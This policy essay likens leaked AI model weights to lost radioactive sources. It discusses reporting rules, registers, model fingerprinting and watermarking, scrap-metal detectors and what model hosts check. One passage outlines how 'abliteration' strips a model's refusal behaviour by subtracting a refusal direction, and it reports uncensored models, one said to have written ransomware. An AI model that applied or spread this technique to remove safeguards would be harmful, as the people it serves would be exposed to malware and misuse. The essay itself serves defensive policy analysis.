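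The EU code has the best reporting trigger of the three for lost weights, because the loss alone can require a report. A company might still dispute whether a breach was "serious", or whether a leak by a customer's employee was a cybersecurity breach. Companies send the reports to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The EU's AI Act still requires companies that have not signed the code to report serious incidents involving their most capable models, but it does not spell out the theft of weights as the code does.

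All these rules apply only to very large models. California's covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, and the EU presumes that a model belongs in its strictest class above 10²⁵. A common estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The largest of Meta's original LLaMA models had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations. That is roughly 1/180 of California's threshold and 1/18 of the EU's. NovelAI's image model and Mistral's Miqu were also far below both thresholds. Even if these rules had been in force at the time, they would not have required a report on any of the three leaks that developers have confirmed.

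Investors may hear about a theft when regulators do not. Companies with shares on American exchanges must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to shareholders. The theft of a leading model would presumably qualify. The public may learn less from the safety laws. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law and plans to publish only anonymised annual summaries. A detailed report could show other thieves how to get in, and the NRC restricts access to its source register for similar reasons.

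Prompt reports are useful even though they can't bring the weights back. Other developers can fix the same security flaw if they have it, police can preserve evidence, and software makers can prepare for attacks that the stolen model makes easier. These steps help more after four hours than after 15 days. By the time Meta wrote to GitHub about LLaMA, the torrents were well established.

### The export record that never started

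The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 could have given the US government a partial register of closed weights, because companies applying for an export licence would have had to name the recipients. But the rule exempted many transfers by companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries, and the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule two days before companies had to start complying with most of it.

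Even a complete set of licence applications would have recorded only the transfers that companies chose to declare, so it would have missed thefts. The records would have helped mainly with leaks by authorised holders, because investigators could have seen which foreign companies had a copy.

### Before and after an escape

A register is most useful while only a few organisations have the weights. The developer knows its cloud providers and early customers, and they could lose their contracts. A regulator could require each of them to log access to the file. It could also require the developer to check with it that any new recipient has permission before sending the weights. GAO's purchases suggest that this check should be compulsory and should not rely on a document the recipient supplies. They also suggest setting the threshold low enough that people can't easily do serious harm with anything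 below it.

In the case of Miqu, such a register of Mistral's early customers, with a differently marked copy for each, would have narrowed the search for the leak considerably. It might also have made the employee who leaked the model more cautious. The register would be less helpful after a theft by outside hackers, because they would not be on it.

Once strangers have downloaded the file, the register becomes a record of who was supposed to have it. Such a record is still useful. Old sales papers helped investigators trace the Juárez cobalt, and a developer's access logs could show when a copy left and through whose account. They could not show how many people have copied it since. The register would be complete only if those people registered themselves, and someone willing to forge a licence to buy caesium would probably not register a stolen model.

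After an escape, governments could keep a shorter list that names the escaped models but not their holders. Developers would supply hashes of the model files and describe what each model can do. Hosts could then refuse to store those files, and defenders would know which abilities to prepare for. But compressing or retraining a model changes its hash, so hosts could not rely on hashes alone.

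## Can an escaped copy be recognised?

A list of escaped models is useful only if someone can match a file or a chatbot to an entry on it, even after compression or retraining has changed the hash. Radioactive sources are easier to recognise because many emit gamma radiation, which passes through air and thin metal.

### How far away a detector works

Gamma rays leave a source in all directions and spread out as they travel. At twice the distance they cover four times the area, so a detector receives a quarter as many. This is the inverse-square law:

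dose rate at d metres = dose rate at 1 metre ÷ d²

About 12 TBq of caesium-137, roughly a quarter of what the Goiânia capsule held, gives a dose rate of 1 sievert an hour at 1 metre. At 100 metres the dose rate is 10,000 times lower, or 100 microsieverts an hour, ignoring absorption by the air.

Natural radiation is far weaker. People outdoors receive an average of about 0.3 millisieverts a year from the ground, according to *Survey of Sydney's natural background radiation confirms it is similarly low*, from the Australian Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety Agency (ARPANSA). Cosmic rays add roughly as much again. Together they give less than 0.1 microsieverts an hour, so the source would raise the reading at 100 metres roughly a thousandfold. ARPANSA's *Australian experts contribute to global radiation report* gives a United Nations estimate of about 3.0 millisieverts a year for people's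 total natural dose, but that includes the radon they breathe in.

Weaker sources are harder to pick out because the natural count fluctuates from one second to the next. Finck and Rääf (2019) explain in *On 'ways to reduce uncertainties in mobile search of radioactive material'* that setting the alarm lower catches more sources but also causes more false alarms. Suppose a detector counts 10 natural rays a second on average, and a source adds another 10 as the detector passes. With the alarm set at 20 counts, a one-second reading has a 53 per cent chance of catching the source, but the crew gets about 12 false alarms an hour. With the alarm at 25, false alarms drop to one every six hours, but the chance of catching the source falls to 16 per cent.

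Searchers must also decide how far apart to make their passes. Finck and Rääf calculate that a helicopter crew looking for an unshielded 1 TBq caesium source can leave 1,100 metres between flight lines. For a source a thousand times weaker, the gap shrinks to 70 metres, so the crew has to fly about 16 times as far to search the same area.

### The capsule in Western Australia

On 10 January 2023 workers in Western Australia packed an industrial gauge for transport, with its caesium-137 source still inside. Two days later a carrier loaded it onto a trailer for the 1,400-kilometre journey from Rio Tinto's Gudai-Darri iron ore mine to Perth. The source was a capsule 8 millimetres long and 6 wide. An email from ARPANSA (2023) gives its activity as 19.9 billion becquerels, about a fifth of the level at which Category 3 begins. The capsule fell out on the way, and nobody noticed until people in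 Perth unpacked the gauge on 25 January.

Even a source this weak could injure someone. ARPANSA's *Missing Source Dose Assessment* (2023) estimated that carrying it in a pocket for an hour would give the most exposed square centimetre of skin more than 5 sieverts, enough to cause ulcers.

The agency also worked out whether a passing vehicle could detect it. The capsule would give 1.643 millisieverts an hour at 1 metre, and therefore

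1.643 ÷ 15² ≈ 0.0073 millisieverts an hour at 15 metres

That is 7.3 microsieverts an hour, still around a hundred times the natural level. A detector in a moving vehicle measures less, because it averages the peak with the weaker readings on either side. At 70 kilometres an hour, a detector averaging over one second would show at least 5 microsieverts an hour, and one averaging over three seconds could show as little as 2.4.

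Shielding was a bigger worry. ARPANSA used concrete as a stand-in for soil and road surface, and calculated that 30 centimetres of it would cut the reading at 15 metres to 0.26 microsieverts an hour. Fifty centimetres would cut it to 0.013, well below natural background, so a van could have driven past a capsule buried that deep without an alarm. The agency recommended searching from both sides of the road so that bumps in the ground were less likely to hide the capsule.

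The Australian Nuclear Science and Technology Organisation (ANSTO) adapted a gamma-ray camera to work from a vehicle and tested it in Sydney on a similar source. On 1 February, a crew driving south of the town of Newman at 70 kilometres an hour saw a spike in gamma rays at 662 kiloelectronvolts, the energy typical of caesium-137, and other instruments in the convoy sounded alarms too (ANSTO, *Radioactive capsule goes missing in Australian outback*). The crew set up the camera outside the vehicle and pinpointed the capsule in about a minute (Grzechnik and Popp, *Something ‘hot’ is missing in the outback*, 2023). It lay two metres from the edge of the highway. The search took seven days (WA Health, *Radioactive capsule found in Pilbara*, 2023).

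The gamma rays showed the crew that there was caesium by the road. A serial number then confirmed that this was the missing capsule, as Nuclear Newswire's *Cs-137 sealed source found in Western Australia* (2023) reports. The searchers needed different evidence to find the capsule and to identify it.

### When detectors fail

The Australian searchers knew what they had lost and which road it had travelled. The IAEA advises against searching for lost sources without such leads, because these searches cost a lot and rarely find anything. It describes a helicopter survey in Georgia, in the Caucasus, that spent 81 hours covering 1,200 square kilometres, mainly the more populated areas, and found one caesium source of about 0.1 billion becquerels. At the end of 2001, the authorities learned of two much more dangerous strontium sources because three woodcutters had suffered serious radiation injuries.

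Some sources also emit gamma rays too weak for a detector to pick up. In May 2000 a British maker of polyester wadding reported losing an americium-241 source of 11.1 billion becquerels. The company had sold the machine containing it to a metal recycler seven months earlier. The recycler had a radiation detector at its gate, but americium's gamma rays have low energy and the source was in a steel housing, so the IAEA thinks the detector probably missed it. Investigators stopped looking after concluding that someone had melted down the source.

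### What makes a model recognisable

A model fingerprint is a measurable trait of weights or outputs that shows which model they came from. Fingerprints can arise by accident during training, or the developer can plant them deliberately as watermarks. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a watermark gives the developer a defence in advance but requires altering the model.

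| Test | What the tester needs | What it measures | Must the developer prepare before an escape? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight comparison | Both models' weights, or matching samples of them | How similar the numbers are | No |
| Independence test | Both models' weights | Whether chance could explain the similarity | No |
| Watermark | The secret key, plus the suspect's weights or a way to question it | Whether the planted mark is there | Yes |
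| Output test | Answers or text from the suspect, and often the original's training records | Whether the suspect behaves like a relative of the original | Only by keeping those records |

A fingerprint is of little use if ordinary changes to the model erase it. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the changes that fingerprints are usually tested against: further training, quantisation, merging with another model, and pruning (removing parts of a model to make it smaller).

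### Comparing the weights

The most direct test lines up the numbers in two files. If a₁ to aₙ are weights from one model and b₁ to bₙ are the weights in the same positions in the other, their cosine similarity is

(a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₙ²))

The result is 1 if the two lists are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Developers start training from random numbers, so the weights of two separately trained models have little in common even when the models share a design. Retraining a finished model usually changes each weight only slightly, and quantisation only rounds it.

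*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a tool that recognises a copy without downloading the whole model. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes out of about 15 gigabytes, always from the same positions, and takes about two minutes on an ordinary connection. A heavily compressed copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

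The tool combines this score with three other measurements, such as how widely the weights vary from layer to layer. Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on 15 public models with documented origins, comparing each with eight possible parents. It identified the right parent in all 13 cases where one of the eight was the parent, and did not report a relationship for any of the 107 unrelated pairs. That is encouraging, but a tool with a true error rate of nearly 3 per cent could still make no mistakes on 107 pairs. Hugging Face hosts nearly three million models, so checking them all with even one error per thousand models would produce almost 3,000 false accusations. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed match, and they designed the tool to give no verdict when the evidence is weak.

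The tool can also work out what went into a merge. Since merging adds up the parents' weights in fixed shares, a sample of the merged model is approximately the same mixture of samples from its parents:

y ≈ α₁x₁ + … + αₖxₖ, where α₁ + … + αₖ = 1

Here y is the sample from the merged model, x₁ to xₖ are samples from the possible parents, and α₁ to αₖ are their shares. The parents usually descend from one common ancestor and look almost identical, so their shares are hard to separate. The tool therefore subtracts the ancestor from each and compares only the changes. In one merge with a published recipe, it recovered the shares to within 0.011. The same arithmetic should work for image models, so the hobbyist who forgot what he had merged might have been able to find out whether he had used NovelAI's weights.

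Long retraining makes direct comparison less reliable. *SELF* (2025) reports that its method, based on deeper mathematical properties of the weights, recognised some models retrained from Llama 2 that an older method missed.

A tester who can run both models can compare their internal signals as well as their weights. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) follows how these signals change from layer to layer, and finds that they take a similar path in derivatives and the original. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) measures the internal pattern that appears when a model refuses a harmful request. This pattern identified 76 derivatives with high accuracy and still worked well after retraining, quantisation and merging. It was weaker in derivatives with broken safety training, which may be the ones a government most wants to recognise.

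### Could the similarity be chance?

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to test whether two models could have started from separate sets of random numbers. It calculates how often two unrelated models would have a similarity score at least as high as the one observed, which can't be read from the score alone.

One test for whether one model was derived from another relies on the order of the thousands of small units in each layer. Ordinary training doesn't favour any particular order, so similar units in two separately trained models should not tend to occupy the same positions, but a retrained copy keeps the original's order. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks how well their positions agree. It combines the results from every layer into a p-value, the probability that two unrelated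 models would agree at least this well.

Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of 21 models that share the design of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama models. The test identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 received. The p-value for Llemma and Llama 2 was still too small for the computer to represent.

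They also compared the leaked Miqu file with Meta's Llama 2-70B. The p-value was again practically zero, which supports the Mistral chief executive's statement that the company had built Miqu from Llama 2. The p-values for two other models with the same design were above 0.5.

The test works only on models that share a design. Its p-values are exact whatever anyone has done to the suspect model, because the calculation relies only on how the developer trained the original. Tampering with the suspect model can make the test miss a copy, but it can't raise the risk of a false match. A second version of the test can compare models of different designs and withstands several kinds of tampering. It has no mathematical guarantee, but on the 141 unrelated pairs its results were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as chance alone would produce. It also worked on a pruned model, Llama 3.2-3B, which Meta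 had made by cutting down a larger one. The test matched each layer of the smaller model to the layer it came from in the larger model.

Neither version shows which of two related models came first, or whether both descend from a third. Zhu and colleagues also count a distilled model as independent of its teacher, because the student started from its own random weights.

### Marks planted in advance

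A developer can train a model to give an unusual answer to a secret question. If a suspect model gives the same answer, it is probably a copy, and the tester doesn't need to see its weights. *FPEdit* (2025) reports that its planted answers survived quantisation to 8 and 4 bits almost perfectly. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), most models kept their planted answers after further training on general instructions or medical conversations.

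If every customer's copy carries the same mark, the mark shows only which model leaked. Several newer methods give each recipient's copy a different mark. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) hides a separate key for each user in the weights. *EmbTracker* (2026) gives each copy its own trigger word, so the developer can find the source of a leak by trying each word in turn.

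*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) describes a watermarking scheme that could serve thousands of customers. It works on models that contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them to process each token. Many of the strongest current models have this design.

Each customer gets a code of 16 symbols, and each symbol has four possible values. That allows 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, codes. The developer trains 64 small adjustments to the weights, one for each value in each position, then builds a customer's copy by adding the 16 that match the customer's code, with no further training. To read a code, the developer gives the model 16 secret trigger phrases. The experts that the router picks in response to each phrase reveal one symbol.

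With access to the weights, Liu and colleagues identified the right customer every time, even among 10,000. With only the text of the model's answers, they recovered 234 of 240 codes in full, using 128 questions per copy, and found no code in unmarked models. They designed the codes so that if a limited number of customers average their copies together, the result still contains evidence of who took part. Marked copies kept about 97 per cent of the original's accuracy across tests of mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and reading. In mathematics, the largest drop was from 67.4 to 62.7 per cent.

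An identifying code in each customer's copy could have helped trace the leaks of both Miqu and LLaMA. It doesn't help if hackers steal the developer's master copy, which has no such code, and the developer can't add a mark to the stolen copy afterwards. Liu and colleagues assume that the developer keeps the master copy secret.

### When the tester sees only answers

A company selling access to an escaped model will not usually show anyone the weights, but a tester can still ask the model questions. The simplest test is whether its answers resemble the original's. Zhu and colleagues found this unreliable. The predictions of CodeLlama, which Meta made by retraining Llama 2, resembled Llama 2's less than those of some independently trained models did. *Stemma* (2026) looks for a finer pattern in how a model's answers divide up the range of possible prompts. It finds that models derived from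 the original preserve its divisions better than unrelated models do.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use the order in which a model read its training data. Models remember recent passages slightly better than earlier ones. The developer takes passages from its training records and measures how probable the suspect model finds each one. It then calculates

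ρ = rank correlation between log p(xᵢ) and tᵢ

where p(xᵢ) is the probability that the suspect gives to passage i, and tᵢ is the passage's place in the original training order. An unrelated model never saw the passages in that order, so its correlation should be close to zero.

Even for a true copy, the correlation is usually only between 0.001 and 0.1, so the tester needs many passages. With a correlation of 0.01 and a million passages, the result is about 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10 standard deviations from zero, which would almost never happen by chance. A developer who shuffled the training data at random can also calculate the exact risk of a false match.

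Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this test on more than 40 models retrained from two open families, Pythia and OLMo, including some made by averaging several retrained versions. The p-value was at most one in 100 million in all but six cases. The three clearest misses were small models that retraining had made much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also worked when the suspect model returned only text and its probabilities had to be estimated from that text. But only someone with the training records can run the test, and many developers keep those records secret.

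### A copy on a private disk

All of these tests require a suspected copy, either a file to compare or a chatbot to question, much as the Australian crew needed the capsule in front of them to read its serial number. The tests can't locate a copy. The crew found the capsule with a radiation detector, but weights on a private disk emit nothing that a detector could pick up.

Someone who runs a private copy may publish its output, which is the closest equivalent to the gamma rays from a lost radioactive source. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested whether a developer could recognise its model from text alone. One method counts phrases that the text shares with different parts of the training data. It needed several hundred thousand tokens even when the model was unchanged, so they consider it impractical for short social media posts. They suggest it might instead help estimate how much of a platform's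 text comes from a given model.

Another method makes near-copies of the model by repeating the last part of its original training with the data in a different order, then checks whether the suspect text fits the real model better than the near-copies. In experiments with very small models, a few hundred tokens were enough. With a 7-billion-parameter model and 640 tokens, the typical p-value was about 0.001, but it varied greatly from sample to sample. The small-model test lost its power once the suspect model had been retrained a little. Each test also checks for only one model, so a developer would have to suspect an escape before looking for it. The developer can't run these tests if whoever has the model keeps both it and its output private.

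### Courts, customers and public sites

Fingerprints are more useful once a copy comes into the open. A developer that sues over a copied model has to show where the model came from, and Liu and colleagues expect that courts could order the defendant to hand over the weights for testing. An exact p-value would let the developer tell the court how likely the test was to produce a false match. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer unwilling to reveal all its training data could disclose part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles, so that an outside expert could repeat the test.

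A dispute in July 2025 shows what can happen without an agreed test. An anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of a Huawei model and an Alibaba model. Huawei denied copying. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the number for days until someone compared it with the scores of unrelated models, which ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. No neutral party could repeat the analysis.

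Even a certain match may not show who made a model or how it leaked. The test that linked Miqu to Llama 2 could not show that Mistral had made Miqu, because that would require Mistral's own file or the watermark Mistral had put in it. A customer's code identifies the copy that leaked, but doesn't show whether the customer was careless, dishonest or the victim of a theft.

Fingerprints can also help on public sites, where anyone can examine the files. More than 60 per cent of the models on Hugging Face name no parent. At two minutes each, checking all of them would take one computer about 11 years, but 1,000 computers could finish in four days. The checker needs something to compare them with, and for a closed model only the developer has the weights. After a theft, the developer could send Hugging Face a modelDNA fingerprint instead of the weights. The fingerprint takes up about 1.5 megabytes,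 far too little to run as a model. The site could then look for retrained or compressed copies that a hash would miss, although the scan would not detect a student model distilled from the stolen one.

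## Can copies be stopped at the places they pass through?

A fingerprint can identify a suspicious file only after somebody finds it. Regulators had the same problem with lost radioactive sources. A register doesn't help with a source that nobody recorded or that arrived from another country, so governments and businesses began checking scrapyards, steelworks and ports, where such sources turn up.

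Lost sources often end up in scrap because their housings are metal, as happened in Juárez and Goiânia. The scrap trade carries material from many small dealers to fewer, larger sites, so one detector at a steelworks gate can check loads from many dealers. The IAEA estimates that tens of thousands of metalworks and foundries worldwide buy scrap to melt, and that scrap supplies about half the material in steel.

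### The melting at Acerinox

On 30 May 1998 the Acerinox steelworks at Los Barrios, in southern Spain, accidentally melted a caesium-137 source. Gil, an official of Spain's radiation regulator, the Nuclear Safety Council (CSN), writes in *The Spanish System for the Radiological Surveillance and Control of Scrap* that the source had arrived by sea in a load of scrap, probably from the United States. Caesium got into the furnace dust, and lorries took some of the dust to two other plants, in Huelva and Badajoz provinces. Both became contaminated, as did a waste site and, to a much lesser extent, a garage for washing the lorries.

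Acerinox had a radiation alarm at one of its gates. The news agency Inter Press Service reported that a company lorry left by another gate and set off the alarm when the driver returned through the front entrance after lunch. The detection was nearly as lucky as the wrong turn at Los Alamos. The agency dates the alarm to 25 May, so either that date or the CSN's date for the melting must be wrong. Bloch von Blottnitz (1998), a member of the European Parliament, wrote in a parliamentary question, *Radioactive gas emission from the Acerinox factory, Cadiz, Spain*, that Acerinox detected contamination in its smoke filters on 2 June, told the CSN on 9 June, and left the public uninformed until 12 June.

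The workers' doses were tiny. Spanish law had not required anyone to check scrap for radiation, and no public body was responsible for doing so. The CSN's monitoring stations could detect radiation levels that would threaten health, but they were not sensitive enough to detect a release like this one. Nearly two years later, workers were still finishing the clean-up at Acerinox and the waste site.

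Cleaning a contaminated smelter can cost tens of millions of dollars, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Health's *Radioactive Material in Scrap Metal Recycling* (2024). Steelworks therefore have a strong financial reason to find a source before they melt it.

### Who pays when someone finds a source

In November 1999, Spanish ministries, the CSN, the national radioactive waste company ENRESA, and the steel and scrap trade associations signed a voluntary agreement, usually called the Spanish Protocol. Trade unions and other metal industries joined later, according to CSN's *Radiological surveillance of metallic materials and Megaport*.

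The United Nations (UNECE) copy of the *Spanish Protocol for Collaboration on Monitoring Radiation of Metallic Materials* (2006) requires members to install detectors and train their staff. They must ask foreign suppliers for a certificate that the load has been checked for radiation, and they may not unload a ship without one. If an alarm sounds, the company keeps the load on its site while a specialist searches it and isolates the radioactive item. The company then notifies the CSN, and ENRESA takes the item away under an authorisation the industry ministry has given in advance. If the source has already melted, the company stops the affected parts of the plant, holds back its products and warns any customers who have received suspect metal.

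ENRESA pays for dealing with sources from within Spain. If a source came from abroad, the company that found it pays and can try to recover the money from its supplier. A company outside the Protocol pays much more, according to the *Analysis of the 2019/2021-questionnaire on orphan sources* by HERCA, an association of European radiation regulators.

The Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Real Decreto 451/2020* (2020) made parts of the Protocol law. It requires steelworks to have a gate detector, portable instruments and a spectrometer to identify the radioactive isotope. Sites that handle no more than 1,000 tonnes of scrap a year need no equipment, though the decree recommends portable instruments. A company outside the Protocol that finds radioactive material must hire a specialist and apply for permission to transfer it to ENRESA. Protocol members don't have to apply, so they avoid that wait.

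A scrapyard that finds a source possesses radioactive material without a licence. A strict regulator could prosecute it, but other yards would then have a reason not to report what they find. Until October 2019, England had a rule to avoid this. Under the UK government's *The management of radioactive items found in scrap metal*, yards would not normally need a permit or face enforcement if they reported the item without delay, kept it secure and disposed of it within six months. The government worried that if a yard refused a load, the load's owner might dump it illegally.

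The IAEA's *Draft Code of Conduct on the Transboundary Movement of Radioactive Material* adds that the yard has usually received the material from somebody else without agreeing to take it. The agency's safety guide recommends encouraging yards to report such finds and suggests that insurance or the state could cover the cost. Scrap dealers have asked for much the same. Enviweb reports that Patrick Neenan of the international recycling federation, speaking at an industry conference, called for free disposal and no penalties for companies that find contaminated metal.

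These arrangements depart from strict control by possession. The state overlooks the unlicensed possession because it wants the source back.

### What detectors catch and what they miss

The CSN counted 1,824 detections of radioactive material in Spanish scrap from 1998 to 2017, when 164 companies belonged to the Protocol. About 49 per cent were metal pieces contaminated with natural radioactivity, and radioactive sources were the second most common find. Many alarms at the gate therefore come from something other than a lost source, but staff have to unload and search the lorry to identify the cause.

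Sources still get through. Of the 19 countries that answered HERCA's survey, 11 knew that their metal industries had melted at least a few sources, and the other eight did not know whether theirs had. The countries reported 30 meltings of americium-241, whose weak gamma rays are hard to detect, and nine of caesium-137. Some plants had melted several sources despite good monitoring at the gate. Scrap can also shield a source in the middle of a large load, according to the IAEA's draft code.

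Ports are a second place to check. Under a 2010 Spanish agreement, officials who detect radiation in a port isolate the package, analyse it, and hand the material to the organisation responsible for radioactive waste. The European Union's *Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom* (2013) requires member states to encourage detection at major metal importers and transit points. It also requires scrap recyclers to report promptly if they know or suspect that they have melted a source.

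### Caesium in a shipment of shrimp

In 2025 American customs officers found caesium-137 in frozen shrimp from Indonesia and told the US Food and Drug Administration, which restricted imports from the exporter, BMS. Jakarta Globe (2025) reports that Indonesian officials traced the shrimp to farms in Lampung and Pandeglang. The ponds and the raw shrimp were clean, so the contamination had probably happened later. BMS processed its shrimp on an industrial estate at Cikande, west of Jakarta. Tempo's *Did Indonesia's Shrimp Radioactive Contamination Come from a Neighboring Factory?* (2025) reports that the investigation then led to a scrap metal plant on the same estate.

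This was the Peter Metal Technology smelter. Some of the highest readings in the area came from its furnace, about 1.5 miles from the shrimp plant, according to Consumer Reports. Investigators think that the company unknowingly melted scrap containing caesium and that the wind spread the dust.

By October the investigation had found contamination at 22 companies, and officials were arranging health checks for more than 1,500 residents, according to Mongabay's *Radioactive leak in Banten exposes workers to danger reveals regulatory failures* (2025). Nine people tested positive for exposure, and a government task force was clearing radioactive scrap from ten storage sites, according to The Jakarta Post's *Govt rushes to clean up cesium 137 spill in Banten* (2025). Investigators traced 15 scrap dealers in the area, according to Indonesia Business Post's *“Special Radiation Emergency” announced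 after Cs-137 contamination in Banten* (2025).

The origin of the source is disputed. In November, Zanidya and Winanti (2025) blamed scrap from abroad in *Lax waste controls behind Indonesian shrimp export crisis*. In December, Pratiwi (2025) reported in *Indonesia* that the task force had traced the contaminated scrap to domestic suppliers. Those suppliers may have been reselling imported scrap. Jakarta Globe's *Indonesia Contains Radioactive Contamination, Assures Exported Shrimp Is Now Safe* reports that officials also sent back 14 containers of contaminated scrap from Jakarta's port, so imports were a problem whether or not they caused this accident.

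The customs check worked even though the officers had no reason to expect caesium in shrimp and didn't know who had lost it. But by then the caesium had spread as dust across an industrial estate. A detector at the smelter's gate might have found it earlier, while it was still a single capsule in a lorry.

### What a host checks

Hugging Face is the closest thing model weights have to a large scrapyard, because files from a huge number of people pass through one company's servers. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the site's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Yet in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models, about 0.2 per cent of its total, with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", which mean that somebody has removed the model's safeguards.

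The models Stokel-Walker names are versions of GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 and other models that their developers published on purpose, so they are not escaped weights in the ordinary sense. They still test how a host enforces its rules in an easy case, because the uploaders labelled the files themselves.

In early October Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber". The same uploader's "unrestricted" Kimi K3.1 stayed on the site, as did another abliterated GLM-5.3 that users could download after accepting some conditions. Another uploader offered a GLM-5.3 derivative "built for offensive cybersecurity" and said the model had produced working ransomware and programs that record a victim's keystrokes in tests. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and left others.

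Hugging Face may have found its rule hard to apply, because it depends on what a model was designed for. A radiation detector, by contrast, measures a physical quantity, and anything above a set level needs investigating. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a program called Heretic for removing safeguards, says the process merely "turns a model into an answering machine". Both a security tester and a criminal may want a model that answers every question about malware.

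Removing an abliterated model also achieves little while the original is available. Andrew Arditi and his colleagues showed in 2024 that a small part of a model's internal machinery can determine whether it refuses a request. A common way to disable it is to compare the model's internal signals on harmful and harmless requests, find the direction r in which they differ, and subtract that part from every signal x:

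x′ = x − (x · r) r

Here r has length 1, and x · r measures how much of the signal points in the direction of r. Anyone with the original weights and suitable hardware can make this change permanent and save the result as a new file.

Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals can do this themselves, but he sees a difference between that and offering the finished models to everyone. The potential harm is also growing. In September Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits for known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts. In separate tests, Anthropic found that the model complied with every harmful request when its safeguards were removed.

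A host would have an easier decision with escaped weights, because it would only need to know which model a file came from. It could compare each upload with fingerprints of the escaped models before letting anyone download it, just as a steelworks puts its main detector at the gate rather than after the furnace. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is downloaded 3 million times a month, or about 100,000 times a day, so a host that took a day to remove an equally popular model would already have helped distribute about 100,000 copies.

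Hosts have less reason to check for leaked models than steelworks have to check for radioactive sources. A melted source can shut a steelworks and cost it millions, but a host loses little by storing a dangerous model and may gain visitors. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face could weaken the incentive further, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run models. A government could change this with a bargain like the one England offered its scrapyards. It could penalize hosts for storing escaped models but exempt those that check uploads and promptly report any escaped models they find.

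### Which models need a data centre

Computing hardware is another place to intervene, but only for models too large for ordinary machines. To run a model, a computer needs enough memory to hold its weights. The table shows how much that is at 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter. The actual requirement is somewhat higher, because common file formats store some weights more precisely and the conversation also takes up memory.

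| Parameters | Memory for the weights | Where it can run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion | 4 gigabytes | An ordinary laptop |
| 30 billion | 15 gigabytes | One consumer graphics card |
| 70 billion | 35 gigabytes | Two 24-gigabyte graphics cards |
| 501 billion | About 250 gigabytes | A costly workstation or a rented server |
| 1 trillion | 500 gigabytes | A data-centre machine, owned or rented |

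The model with 501 billion parameters is Beam, which the American company Reflection AI released in October 2026. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, notes that it activates only 23 billion of them for each query. This makes it much faster than its size suggests. At 4 bits, the computer reads about 11.5 gigabytes of weights for each token, so a machine that reads 250 gigabytes a second from memory could produce at most

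250 ÷ 11.5 ≈ 22 tokens a second

That is faster than most people read. But the machine still has to hold all 501 billion parameters, because the next token may use different ones.

Running a trillion-parameter model requires buying an unusual machine, connecting about 21 graphics cards of 24 gigabytes each, or renting hardware from a cloud company. Customer checks at cloud companies would therefore cover most users of the largest models but almost no users of 8-billion-parameter models. They would also miss anyone wealthy enough to own the hardware, including most governments and many criminal groups.

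### How a ban on Chinese models might work

American politicians spent much of 2026 arguing over Chinese open-weight models. Developers released these models deliberately, so the weights were not leaked, but the debate gives some idea of how a government might restrict weights that anyone can already get.

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on. What a ban would look like depends on whether it applies to government departments, to companies that use models in their business, to hosts and cloud providers, or to everyone who has a copy. Each of these options covers more copies than the one before and is harder to enforce.

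Congress has started with the government's own use of AI models. A House bill introduced on 1 October, the China FIREWALL Act, would stop federal agencies from using or buying models made by "foreign entities of concern", including models built into other companies' software. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would require the Department of Defense to ban models from listed Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Zhou reports that neither bill had become law by mid-October and that there was no general ban on commercial use.

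The government can enforce such rules fairly easily, because it can write them into contracts and refuse to pay a supplier who breaks them. It also needs to fix some of its own systems. In September, Reuters reported that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

The defence bill also covers models whose weights or training outputs come substantially from a restricted model through retraining, quantisation, merging or distillation. Without this provision, a supplier could compress a banned model, rename it and sell it. An inspector with the weights could recognise many retrained or merged copies, but would need the supplier's training records to prove distillation. People are also likely to argue over what counts as "substantially". For example, an American company developed Composer 2, a model in the programming tool Cursor, from a version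 of Moonshot's Kimi.

The Trump administration has considered a milder measure for private business. According to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story from November, officials discussed making companies disclose on their websites if they use Chinese models. Three people familiar with the plan said it was meant to discourage use of the models without imposing new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Reuters could not tell whether the idea was gaining support.

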